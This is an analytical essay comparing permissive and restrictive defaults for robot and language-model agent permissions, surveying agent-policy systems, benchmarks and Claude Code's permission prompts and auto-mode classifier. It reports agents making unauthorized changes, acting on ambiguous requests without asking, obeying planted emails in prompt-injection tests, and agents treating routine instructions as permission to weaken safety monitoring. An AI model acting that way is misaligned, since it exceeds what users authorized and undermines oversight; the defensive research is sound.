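The default in a formal language usually doesn't depend on how the rules are worded. Suppose the designer of the box-moving robot writes that it may push the box over bare floor, cross the rug and slide the chair. Most people would assume that the robot should do nothing else, and they would be surprised if it broke the vase. LTL cannot express these three permissions, and in a language that can express them but has a permissive default, they change nothing, so the robot may still break the vase.

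The opposite mismatch occurs if the designer uses a language with a restrictive default and writes only that the robot must not bump into people or enter a wet cell. A person would assume that the robot may otherwise do its work, but under that default it is not even allowed to push the box.

It seems safer for a program to keep its default fixed and use the phrasing as a check than to infer the default from the phrasing, as people do. If the program inferred the default, a designer who added one permission to a long list of prohibitions, just to settle a question about the rug, might change the status of every action that nobody had mentioned. With a fixed default, the phrasing can still reveal a possible mistake. If an author writes only permissions in a permissive language, the program can ask whether the author meant to forbid everything else.

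### Deliberate silence and oversight

In the experiments, the rule book's silence about a barn was informative. Participants knew that the book had only two rules, that the farm had four barns and that an older mouse taught the rules, so they had good reason to think the teacher had considered the green barn. If the farmer later built a purple barn, its absence from the old rule book would not show whether it was permitted, because the book's author would have left it out either way.

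The same holds for anything a designer failed to foresee. Let *p* be the probability that the author would want an action forbidden, judged before reading the list. Let *e* be the probability that the author would leave such an action off a list of prohibitions by oversight. If the action is missing from the list, the probability that the author would want it forbidden is

*pe* / (*pe* + 1 − *p*)

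For illustration, suppose *p* is 0.1 for sliding a chair and 0.9 for breaking a vase.

| Unlisted action | Author overlooks nothing (*e* = 0) | Author overlooks one in ten (*e* = 0.1) | Author never considered the action (*e* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide the chair | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Break the vase | 0% | 47% | 90% |

If the author never misses a prohibition, the list's silence shows that both actions are permitted. If the author misses one prohibition in ten, silence is still good evidence that the action involving the chair is permitted, but the one involving the vase is close to equally likely to be permitted or prohibited. If the author never considered the action, the list adds nothing to what the reader already believed. This may be part of why people hesitate to infer that harmful actions are permitted, since even a small chance of oversight matters a great deal for those actions.

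A reader who trusts an author too much can also stop looking for other explanations. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) argue that teaching helps children learn the target material quickly but limits the range of hypotheses they consider. Programs can depend on the same trust, though even careful speakers can't be specific about situations they haven't thought of. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022), for example, describes a norm-learning system that assumes a speaker giving instructions is responsible for being as specific as possible.

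Written rules can also permit something that most people who follow them would reject. Gaus and Nichols recall a 1981 cricket match in which New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball to tie with Australia. The Australian captain, Greg Chappell, told his brother Trevor to roll the ball along the ground, which made it impossible to hit a six. Officials ruled the delivery legal, but it caused such an outcry that the Australian prime minister became involved.

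When the absence of a rule carries no information, a default needs some other justification. Gaus and Nichols argue for liberty as the default because people in open societies constantly meet new circumstances, and can explore them more effectively if they don't need permission first. This argument is reasonable for people, who restrain each other through unwritten rules like the one Chappell broke, but weaker for an agent that maximizes reward and knows only its written specification.

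### Telling a program which lists are complete

An author can help readers tell deliberate omissions from oversights by stating which lists of rules are complete. The robot's designer might declare the rules about furniture complete, but not the rules about fragile objects. The robot could then apply its default to an unlisted chair and ask about an unlisted vase.

Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, tested whether language models follow declarations of this kind, although for missing facts rather than missing rules. In one scenario, a software service may go into production if it has passed its tests and has approval. The record shows that it passed the tests but doesn't mention approval. Each scenario comes in three versions with the same facts and different instructions about gaps:

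- Under an open-world assumption, whether the service may go into production is unknown.
- Under a closed-world assumption, the answer is no.
- Under a local closed-world assumption, the answer is no if the prompt declares the record complete on which services may go into production, and unknown otherwise.

The six models, from DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta, answered between 71 and 99.9 percent of the 960 questions correctly. But a program that always applies one of the three rules can score 70 percent, so Belardinelli and colleagues also counted how often a model got all three versions right in the 192 scenarios where the instruction changes the answer. This rate ranged from 18 percent for Llama 4 Scout to 99 percent for Llama 4 Maverick.

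The models had the most trouble with local completeness, where the prompt declares the relevant list complete. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly treated a missing fact as false in 62 percent of these cases and Mistral Medium 3.5 in 57 percent. Both otherwise tended to answer "unknown". In a version where the models had to approve, deny or request more information, five of the six requested information in 21 to 46 percent of the cases they should have denied. Llama 4 Maverick never did, which suggests that the instructions were clear enough to follow.

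Changing a declaration also caused errors. In a test with three-turn dialogues, the prompt declared nothing complete in the first turn, everything complete in the second and only a smaller set complete in the third. In half of the dialogues, the smaller set still covered the question, so the third answer should have matched the second. Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" in 97 percent of these cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 4 percent.

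Every ClosureBench prompt states how to treat missing information, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model would infer a default from phrasing, as people do with the barns. May suggests that AI could help test Nichols's theory of how people come to make such inferences. If AI systems failed to learn moral rules under the same learning conditions as children, that might count as evidence against the theory.

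## Default-deny permissions for language-model agents

The models in ClosureBench only answered questions, so a wrong guess about a missing rule did no damage. A language-model agent can also send email, edit files and move money, so a wrong guess can do damage when no rule covers one of these actions. Security engineers call the restrictive default "default-deny".

A language-model agent acts through tool calls. Each call names a tool, such as one for sending email, and supplies its arguments, such as the recipient and the text. A separate program can compare the call with a policy before running it. This works well for most tools, but less well for one that runs Python scripts, because a script could do almost anything.

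### Changes that nobody authorized

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents make changes outside their task. Its benchmark, SABENCH, contains 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorized and, apart from minor bookkeeping, counted any other change as collateral damage. They judged the agents by a restrictive default, but nothing stopped the agents from making other changes. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage. If the agent also comments on the linked internal ticket, the comment counts as collateral damage even if it is helpful.

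Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted each task once and made an unauthorized change in 15.2 percent of the 2,211 runs. In about half of those runs, the change was visible to someone outside the workspace. A model's rate of unauthorized changes was only weakly related to how well it did its tasks. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both reached the goal in about 88 percent of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5 percent and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9 percent.

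More than half of the unauthorized changes came from ambiguous requests. If a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email and two emails match, the agent is not allowed to change anything until the user says which one. Despite instructions to ask, the models acted without asking in 38.8 percent of these cases. In the other tasks, they made unauthorized changes in 8.4 percent of runs.

The paper also reports unauthorized changes in 12.8 percent of the runs that met their goal. This figure is misleading because the ambiguous tasks have no goal conditions, so every run of them counts as a success. Without those tasks, the figure is 4.1 percent. When the request was clear, most unauthorized changes happened in runs that also failed, such as when an agent replied to the wrong email.

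An enforced whitelist would have blocked all of these changes, because the researchers had already written one for each task. For an ordinary request, someone still has to write one.

### Where a policy comes from

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, survey recent systems and distinguish three kinds of policy:

- Explicit rules, which people write in advance or a program extracts from an organization's documents.
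- Constraints derived from the task, which a program, usually a language model, works out from the user's request.
- User preferences, which the system either asks about or predicts from the user's earlier choices.

One system can combine several of these. Janus, for example, first applies a user's standing rules, then passes any call the rules don't approve to an assistant that can consult the user.

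Zhou and Zhang also distinguish information from authority. An agent can learn from an invoice how much a plumber charges, but the invoice gives it no authority to pay.

Which permissions an agent needs depends on its plan. If *A*(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires and *G* is the set the agent already has, the agent should look for an adequate plan with *A*(π) ⊆ *G*. For example, an agent preparing a report from a set of records could process them locally or upload them to an analysis service, but only the second plan requires permission to disclose them. If the local plan is adequate, the agent has no reason to ask for that permission.

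### Hand-written rules with a permissive default

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language for explicit rules. One of their examples covers an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here an attempted transfer. The check is the condition the rule tests, and the exclamation mark means "not". If the recipient isn't a family member, the agent must wait for the user to inspect the transfer. Other rules can stop the agent, make it reconsider, or run a different action.

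AgentSpec has a permissive default, since a call that triggers no rule goes ahead. But a rule can set a restrictive default for one kind of action by including a whitelist. For example, one rule for a household robot stops it from pouring liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. This protects laptops and any other objects the rule's author never thought of.

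In a test with household tasks, hand-written rules prevented every hazardous task. Without the rules, the robot completed up to 79 percent of the tasks in some hazard categories. The rules reduced the share of safe tasks it completed only from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the result shows that the rule language can express suitable rules, which is easier than thinking of them before anything has gone wrong.

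They also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write rules after seeing a tenth of the examples. For an agent that runs code, these rules caught 87 percent of the risky programs. Some of the misses came from copying the examples too closely. The model protected the system files mentioned in the examples but not similar ones, which the agent could still delete under a permissive default. Another rule was too broad. The model was told to prevent harmful pouring but banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

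### Policies for a single task

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, argue that no fixed policy suits an agent with many different jobs. Deleting email may be fine when the user wants to clear out junk, but not when they want a summary. In their system, Conseca, a language model writes a new policy for each request. When a user called Alice asked the agent to answer urgent work emails, the policy included these entries:

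- The agent may send an email if the sender is Alice, the recipient has a work address and the subject contains "urgent".
- The agent may not delete emails, because the task doesn't involve deleting any.

A simple program then checks each call against the policy and refuses any that the policy doesn't allow. Since the program only matches text patterns, an attacker can't make it allow a forbidden call by hiding instructions in an email.

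Tsai and Bagdasarian compared Conseca with two fixed policies on 20 office tasks. With no policy, a basic agent completed 14.0 tasks on average. It completed 12.2 under a permissive policy that banned only deletion, and none under a restrictive policy that banned every change, because every task required the agent to write something. With Conseca, it completed 12.0. The agent therefore completed almost as many tasks under a restrictive default as under a permissive one, provided the list of allowed actions fitted the task.

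The agent usually completed some tasks without a policy but not with Conseca, including writing an agenda from emails and saving a summary of important emails. The paper attributes losses like these to refusals of steps that the task didn't strictly require. For example, an agent might be refused the harmless step of creating an empty summary file before writing to it, and then fail to find another way to proceed.

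Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, also derive the policy from the task, but let it change as the agent learns more. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. In slightly simplified notation, one of their rules is:

```
allow send_slack_msg when { to == "alice" }
```

This lets the agent send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, but only to Alice. A rule can also include a fallback for blocked calls, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent tries something else. The program checks "forbid" rules before "allow" rules, unlike XACML's deny-unless-permit, and it blocks any call that matches no rule.

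A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and may later propose changes. Before a change takes effect, a separate program uses logic to compare *A*(*P*), the set of calls the old policy *P* allows, with *A*(*P*′), the set the new policy *P*′ allows. If *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), the new policy allows no new calls, and the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise, someone has to approve it. An email with hidden instructions therefore can't give the agent new permissions unless someone approves them. In one set of tests, only 6 percent of changes needed approval.

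An organization can add a general policy that takes priority over the task policy. Shi and colleagues claim that the two together can never allow a call outside the set that the general policy allows, but their algorithm doesn't guarantee this. They treat calls that the general policy has no rule for as forbidden, but the algorithm checks those calls against the task policy, which may allow them. The guarantee holds only for calls that the general policy explicitly forbids.

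The table compares the three systems. AgentDojo and ASB are benchmarks in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads.

| System | A call that no rule covers | Effect on harmful actions | Effect on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Goes ahead | Hazardous household tasks fell from as much as 79% in a category to 0% | Safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% |
| Conseca | Refused | The agent no longer obeyed a planted email when its task was something else | Fell from 14.0 to 12.0 out of 20 |
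| Progent | Refused | On AgentDojo, successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%; on ASB, they fell from 70.3% to 3.9% | About the same |

The rows come from different tests, so they don't show which default works better. Progent's results are impressive because the researchers automatically approved every proposed expansion, which simulates a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the policies, no attack in AgentDojo succeeded. These tests measure resistance to attackers, but an agent that oversteps on its own, as in SABENCH, may do so with a tool that its task requires.

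The drop in completed tasks was small partly because the agents could often work around a refusal. On AgentDojo, the researchers had also allowed harmless read-only tools in advance, though on ASB they allowed none and the agents still completed about as many tasks. Zhou and Zhang recommend that benchmarks also count permitted plans that a policy wrongly rejects, since the number of completed tasks can hide these mistakes.

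### Paying an invoice

Suppose a user attaches a file called invoice.pdf and tells an agent to "pay this invoice". The agent has tools for reading files, listing past transactions, sending money and sending email. Under a policy in Progent's style, the first rule might be:

```
allow read_file when { path == "invoice.pdf" }
```

The request mentions neither a recipient nor an amount, so the first policy can't yet include a precise rule for the payment. The agent reads the invoice and learns that a plumber is charging $480, payable to account 4417. The language model then proposes a second rule:

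```
allow send_money when { to == "4417" and amount == 480 }
```

The user has to approve this rule because it allows a new call. The table shows what happens to the calls the agent might make next.

| Call | Matching rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Send $480 to account 4417 | Second rule | Allowed |
| Send $480 to account 9902, which a forged email gives as the plumber's new account | None | Refused |
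| List past transactions to check whether the user has already paid | None | Refused |
| Send $480 to account 4417 again because the first attempt timed out | Second rule | Allowed |

The program correctly refuses the payment to account 9902, but it should allow the agent to list transactions, since a careful assistant would check whether the user had already paid. It refuses that call because the policy includes only the calls that seemed necessary when the model wrote it. After the refusal, the agent may pay without checking.

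A designer could avoid this by allowing read-only tools for every task, if the user doesn't mind the agent seeing their transactions. The user could also add the missing permission. Sharma and Grossman's *AC4A* (2026) describes a dashboard that shows which permission a refused call needs, so the user can grant it before the agent tries again. If nobody grants it, the agent may have to give up. According to THE Journal, Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

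The second payment shows a different problem. Progent's rules apply to each call separately, so a rule that allows a $480 payment also allows a second one. The model could withdraw the rule after a successful payment, but a timeout leaves it unclear whether the payment succeeded. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a study by Li in which agents repeated a change in 56 to 74 percent of episodes where the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice. Li also found that repeats fell from 28 to 4 percent when each operation had an identifier that let the receiving service detect duplicates.

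Zhou and Zhang suggest combining these identifiers with a shared record that reserves the payment before any agent makes it. They warn that identifiers alone may fail, because an agent that makes a new plan after a timeout might split the payment or use another tool. The service would then treat this as a new request.

AgentSpec and Conseca would handle a plumber's invoice differently. AgentSpec's transfer rule would pause the payment because the plumber isn't a family member. If that were the only rule, the agent could check past transactions without asking for permission.

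Conseca would have trouble with the payment itself. To protect the policy from attackers, Tsai and Bagdasarian don't let the language model that writes it read untrusted documents. The model therefore can't get the account number from the invoice, so its policy must either allow payments to any account or block the payment. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this limits what the system can permit when a step depends on data the agent hasn't read yet. A trusted list of the user's regular payees would help only if the user had paid the plumber before.

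### What people do with approval prompts

Default-deny systems often ask the user for approval instead of refusing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before every file change and shell command, though users could write rules that allowed some of these in advance (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*).

Users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading the prompts. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval, which suggests that they look more carefully when a question covers the whole task.

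Many users also avoided the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allowed any Python program, which in practice permits almost everything, because permission to run Python includes every way of running it. Permission for an action works the same way in Segerberg's logic. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off.

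Anthropic then hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Standing rules could reduce the number of prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether they also protect people better. The 113 participants had no professional software background. One group approved each action separately, and another had a model review them. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Everyone then supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went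 beyond what the user had requested.

The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach. Its rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve every action, and 14.5 points lower than that of the group with automatic review. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was working. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules permitted the other 15.

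Five of the 18 actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically. None of these was an overreach, so the study's permissive default for uncategorized actions did no harm. Yan also built a program for real tools that uses the opposite default and asks the user about any call without a rule.

These results suggest that asking the user for approval is a weak way to enforce a restrictive default. If people approve nearly every prompt, the agent can do almost as much as it could under a permissive default, and the user still has to answer the prompts.

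### From prompts to automatic review

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposals and five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on automated review that they can't easily understand. Anthropic moved from repeated approval to automated review in August 2026, when it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had chosen another mode.

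In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in its project without review, since users can inspect and undo the edits. Users' narrow rules still apply, but rules that would allow any Python program do not. A language-model classifier reviews most other actions. When it blocks one, the agent looks for another way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

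The classifier's instructions also contain a restrictive default, under which anything the agent does on its own initiative is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize the agent to delete a batch of them. A language model has to interpret this default, whereas Progent and Conseca check each call with a fixed procedure.

Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, and it blocked 0.4 percent of harmless calls. It also missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Agents can make the same mistake. In October 2026, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission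 to weaken its safety monitoring.

The classifier did much better than people in the study with 1,053 testers, blocking 89 percent of the dangerous commands. The comparison probably overstates its advantage, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

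## What a missing entry costs under each default

If a designer forgets to list a permission under a restrictive default, the agent refuses to do something harmless, whereas if they forget a prohibition under a permissive default, the agent may do damage. Anthropic's classifier failed in the same two ways, blocking some harmless calls and letting some harmful ones through.

### Fail-safe defaults

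The classic argument for preferring the first kind of mistake comes from computer security. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for protecting information on shared computers. Under one of them, fail-safe defaults, designers start by giving no one access and then specify who may have it. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier.

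Part of Saltzer and Schroeder's argument is that nobody thinks carefully about every file in a large system, and a file that nobody considered is safer closed than open. They also argue that a forgotten permission is easier to notice than a forgotten prohibition. If an administrator forgets a permission, someone who needs the file is refused and complains. A forgotten prohibition lets the wrong people read the file, which may go unnoticed because nothing goes wrong in normal use.

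The difference grows when a mistake repeats until someone corrects it. Suppose people notice nine in ten wrongful refusals but only one in twenty wrongful accesses. A missing permission then causes an average of about 1.1 wrongful refusals by the time someone notices, while a missing prohibition causes an average of 20 wrongful accesses.

The argument carries over only partly to a robot. A broken vase is usually easy to notice, but by then the harm has already happened. A missing permission is easy to notice only if it stops the task or the agent reports it. If a delivery robot isn't permitted to cross the rug but can go around it, it takes the twelve-step route every day, and its owner may never learn that adding one entry would halve the trip.

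A designer can make both kinds of mistake more visible by logging every unlisted action that the agent takes or rules out. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly discussed how a reliable record of a leak can sometimes replace complete secrecy. For example, an army that knows an enemy has seen its battle plan may be able to draw up a new one. Such records help only when there is still time to limit the harm.

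### Whether an incomplete whitelist is safe

Turner made a parallel claim about whitelists for side effects. An incomplete whitelist, TurnTrout wrote, means "missed opportunities, but not unsafe behavior".

If the whitelist is a strict constraint, the complete list allows every plan that the incomplete list allows. So if every plan under the complete list is safe, every plan under the incomplete list is safe too. The robot that may not cross the rug, for example, takes longer but breaks nothing.

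The argument depends on the premise that everything the complete list allows is safe. A whitelist always allows the agent to do nothing, so the premise is false where inaction does harm. If someone has left a tap running and the list has no entry for turning it off, the robot leaves the tap alone and the room floods. Krakovna and colleagues wouldn't count the flood as a side effect, because the agent didn't cause it, but it still harms the owner. Turner's claim holds here only if "unsafe behavior" doesn't include failing to act.

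A missing entry can also lead an agent to cause damage itself. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, wind blows through an open door and breaks a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Each whitelist entry covers a change in only one direction, so a designer might list the change from closed to open and forget the reverse. If the penalty covers only immediate effects, the agent is then penalized for closing the door but not for the broken vase, so it leaves the door open.

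Entries that are too broad also undermine the premise. Turner imagines an agent that has a can of blue paint and must find the shortest path of blue tiles to a goal. An ordinary agent may paint red tiles blue to create a shortcut. A whitelist would penalize this unless the examples used to build it included a decorator painting a red tile blue. In that case, the list lacks an exception to one of its permissions, which has the same effect as a missing prohibition under a permissive default.

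The premise also fails when the list's categories don't capture the damage, as with the erased hard drive or the floor that the agent comes to see as loose tiles. Turner assumed that the categories would capture most bad side effects at least indirectly. Pollution, for example, might not change any object's class at first but might change many later. The penalty covers those later changes only if it extends far enough into the future and the agent can predict them.

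Because of these gaps, omitting a harmless permission can cause harm. Suppose the robot carries a strong magnet, and it can deliver the box either by a six-step route across the rug or by an eight-step route over a hard drive. With an entry that permits dirtying the rug, it takes the six-step route. Without that entry, it takes the eight-step route, because no object changes class along it, and erases the owner's data. With a shorter list, a clingy agent also has more of other people's changes to prevent.

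### A decision rule for unlisted changes

How sure should a designer be that an unlisted change is acceptable before allowing it? As an illustration, suppose the change saves 2 points if it is acceptable and costs 100 if it isn't. Let *p* be the probability that it is acceptable. The expected values are:

- permitting it: 2*p* − 100(1 − *p*)
- forbidding it: 0
- asking first, at a price of 0.5 points: 2*p* − 0.5

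Permitting the change is better than forbidding it only if *p* is above 100/102, or about 98 percent. In general, the threshold is *c*/(*b* + *c*), where *b* is the saving and *c* is the loss from a mistake. If a mistake lost only 4 points, the threshold would be 4/6, or about 67 percent.

| Chance that the change is acceptable | Permit | Forbid | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −79.6 | 0 | −0.1 | Forbid |
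| 90% | −8.2 | 0 | 1.3 | Ask |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0 | 1.48 | Ask |
| 99.9% | 1.9 | 0 | 1.5 | Permit |

With these point values, asking is best whenever the chance is between 25 and 99.5 percent. If the penalty for asking were more than 2 points, asking would never be worthwhile, because the answer can't save more than that.

The value of asking also depends on the person answering correctly. Suppose the person always approves acceptable changes but catches only some of the unacceptable ones. If a change has a 90 percent chance of being acceptable, asking beats forbidding only if the person catches more than 87 percent of unacceptable changes. If the person caught 13.6 percent, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, asking would be worth −7.3 points, only slightly better than permitting the change without asking.

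Forbidding can also be worth less than 0. If a refusal would let the tap run and cause 20 points of damage, permitting the change would become the better choice at about a 78 percent chance instead of 98. At 90 percent, the agent should then act even if it can't ask anyone.

If an agent searches for the best plan, the designer should estimate *p* for the changes the agent would actually choose. Even if 99 percent of all unlisted changes are harmless, the ones that save the most steps may be much riskier, and a permissive default leads the agent to make those.

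### Rigidity

A restrictive default excludes good solutions that nobody foresaw. The robot could use a trolley in the corner to roll the box to its destination, which would please its owner, but the list has no entry for moving the trolley, so the default forbids it.

Missing whitelist entries affect long plans most, because a single unlisted change rules out the whole plan. If a whitelist covers 95 percent of the harmless changes and a plan needs ten of them, the chance that all ten are on the list is about 60 percent. For a plan that needs 50, it is about 8 percent. These figures assume that omissions are independent. But a designer who forgets one change in the kitchen has probably forgotten several there, so omissions cluster, and some long plans will be unaffected.

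Turner acknowledged this drawback, warning that whitelisting could leave people in a "tolerable yet sub-optimal future". He suggested letting the agent propose new entries, for instance when it notices one missing entry blocking many otherwise rewarding plans. This would also reveal missing permissions that an agent now works around without anyone noticing. Turner wanted the agent to be indifferent to whether a person approves its proposals, so that it would not manipulate that person. He also expected people to approve some entries by mistake, so the agent should still check when an outcome might not be what they wanted.

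### How the list grows and goes out of date

A whitelist also goes out of date when a new kind of object appears. Suppose a warehouse lets its robot open cardboard boxes and then switches to plastic crates. The entry for cardboard boxes doesn't cover crates, so the robot can't do the job it did the day before. A list of prohibitions can go out of date just as easily, as when someone put a lamp in the vase's room. But the robot keeps working in that case, so people may not notice the missing prohibition until the lamp breaks.

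With *n* classes of object, there are *n*(*n* − 1) directed changes from one class to another. Ten classes give 90 changes, and 100 classes give 9,900. Adding one class to the 100 creates 200 more changes, one to and one from each existing class.

Many of these changes are impossible, and a designer doesn't have to list all the rest. A whitelist needs only the acceptable changes that are useful to the agent, while a list of prohibitions needs every harmful change the agent might make. The whitelist may be far shorter for a robot that only carries boxes, but longer for a household assistant with hundreds of jobs.

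A whitelist can be much shorter if the program treats every chain of entries as a direct permission. Five entries that lead in a circle through five colors then allow all 20 possible repaintings. But this also makes a careless entry more dangerous. Suppose the agent may make any change within each of two groups of ten classes. One new entry from the first group to the second would then permit 100 changes, because the agent can start from any class in the first group and end at any class in the second.

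### Declare and flowcharts

Designers of business software have long used both defaults. A workflow system guides staff through a process such as handling an insurance claim. Traditional systems follow a flowchart, so staff can take only the steps the designer has drawn. Declare, a system from Eindhoven University of Technology, instead uses constraints written in LTL. *Declarative workflows* (van der Aalst, Pesic and Schonenberg, 2009) describes its principle as "anything is possible as long as it is not explicitly forbidden".

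Their example is a hospital's process for patients who may have a fracture:

- The specialist examines the patient first.
- Surgery, fixation and a cast all require an earlier X-ray.
- Every patient gets at least one of these three treatments or a sling.
- No patient gets both a cast and fixation, or in LTL, ¬(F *cast* ∧ F *fixation*).

No constraint mentions medication, so the specialist can give painkillers at any time. In a flowchart, the designer would have to draw medication at every point where a patient might need it, and if the designer forgot one, a patient at that point would have to wait. To rule out giving a patient both a cast and fixation, the designer would also have to decide when the specialist chooses between them and whether either treatment can be repeated. Van der Aalst and colleagues argue that this forces designers to specify more than they want to. In *Improving the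 understandability of declarative process discovery results using easyDeclare* (2026), Blasilli, Ferro and colleagues likewise consider Declare better suited to unstable settings with many exceptions, because a few constraints cover many possible courses of events.

Declare is permissive about the order and number of steps but not about which activities exist. The software offers staff only the activities in the model, so if the designer left out physiotherapy, a specialist can't select it.

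The permissive part of the model also has gaps. "Medication" includes anticoagulants, which can cause dangerous bleeding during an operation, and no constraint stops the specialist from giving them just before surgery. The omission does little harm in a hospital because a trained specialist knows not to do this, but an agent that knew only the model would have no reason to avoid it.

Repairing such a gap is usually easy. If new guidelines required an X-ray before a sling, the designer could add the sling to an existing constraint, even while the hospital was treating patients. Declare would then replay each current patient's history against the new model and switch only those whose history fits. A patient who had already received a sling without an X-ray would stay under the old model. Pesic, Schonenberg and colleagues accept in *Constraint-Based Workflow Models* that even flexible models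 may need changes like this as a business evolves.

For highly restricted behavior, Van der Aalst and colleagues recommend the traditional approach, in which "everything is forbidden unless explicitly specified". Drawing ten steps in a fixed order is simpler than writing constraints to exclude every other order. This difficulty persists in newer constraint languages, where even a sequence of two activities can require an elaborate set of constraints (Abbad-Andaloussi, Schütt and colleagues, 2026, *Improving the Understandability of Conceptual Models via Abstract Notation Engineering*).

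### What readers understand

A reviewer who misunderstands what a model permits is unlikely to spot a missing rule, so it matters which kind of model people read more accurately. In *Imperative versus Declarative Process Modeling Languages* (2012), Pichler, Weber and colleagues tested 27 students on four processes, each available as a flowchart and as an equivalent set of Declare-style constraints. Every student saw two processes in each form and answered sets of four questions about them.

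With flowcharts, the students answered 3.06 of four questions correctly on average and took 1.98 minutes per set. With constraints, they answered 2.53 correctly and took 2.50 minutes. The researchers had expected constraints to do better on questions about the overall conditions for an outcome, but the students scored higher with flowcharts on these too, 2.87 to 2.44. The students already knew flowcharts fairly well and had little experience with constraints, which may explain part of the gap.

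Constraints are also difficult because they interact. Suppose one rule requires an approval after every change to an order, and another allows exactly one approval. Together they forbid any change after the approval, although neither rule does so alone. A reader of a permissive model therefore can't assume that a step is allowed just because no single rule forbids it. *Understanding Declare models* (Haisjackl, Barba and colleagues, 2014) reports two studies in which people thought aloud as they worked out the meaning of models based on real processes. Most handled single constraints well but struggled with combinations.

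Some of the difficulty comes from the way Declare draws its rules. Figl, Di Ciccio and Reijers (2020), in *Do Declarative Process Models Help to Reduce Cognitive Biases*, found that 75 participants reasoned worse about written rules when they also had Declare diagrams, probably because they misread the lines between activities. Blasilli and colleagues redesigned the symbols and found that people handled complex tasks more effectively with them. Abbad-Andaloussi and colleagues replaced common groups of constraints with single symbols in a related language, and users preferred the new version and considered it clearer. Better notation can reduce the disadvantage, but the two redesign studies compared new symbols only with old ones, so they don't show whether readers would now do as well as they do with flowcharts.

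### Setting the default by area or by stakes

A designer can use different defaults for different parts of a process. Van der Aalst and colleagues suggest combining languages and have connected Declare to YAWL, a more traditional workflow system. A hospital could then let specialists choose the order of most treatments but use a flowchart for a procedure with fixed steps, such as a blood transfusion.

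Declare also lets a designer compromise between allowing and forbidding by making a constraint optional, with a warning and a severity level. In the fracture model, rehabilitation after surgery is optional because young patients with minor fractures may not need it. If the specialist tries to close a case without it, the software displays a warning but lets them continue. The hospital can later check how often staff ignored the warning. If they ignored it in 90 percent of cases, van der Aalst and colleagues suggest either dropping the constraint or making it mandatory.

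An agent's default can depend on the stakes, much as Olson and colleagues advise for sensitive acts. Suppose an agent has 100 opportunities to make an unlisted change. Each change has a 90 percent chance of being acceptable and saves 2 points if it is. A mistake loses 4 points for 80 of the changes, such as sliding furniture, and 100 points for the other 20, which involve fragile objects. As before, asking a question loses 0.5 points, and the person always answers correctly.

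| Default | 80 low-stakes changes | 20 high-stakes changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit everything | 112 | −164 | −52 |
| Forbid everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permit low-stakes changes, forbid high-stakes ones | 112 | 0 | 112 |
| Permit low-stakes changes, ask about high-stakes ones | 112 | 26 | 138 |
| Ask about everything | 104 | 26 | 130 |

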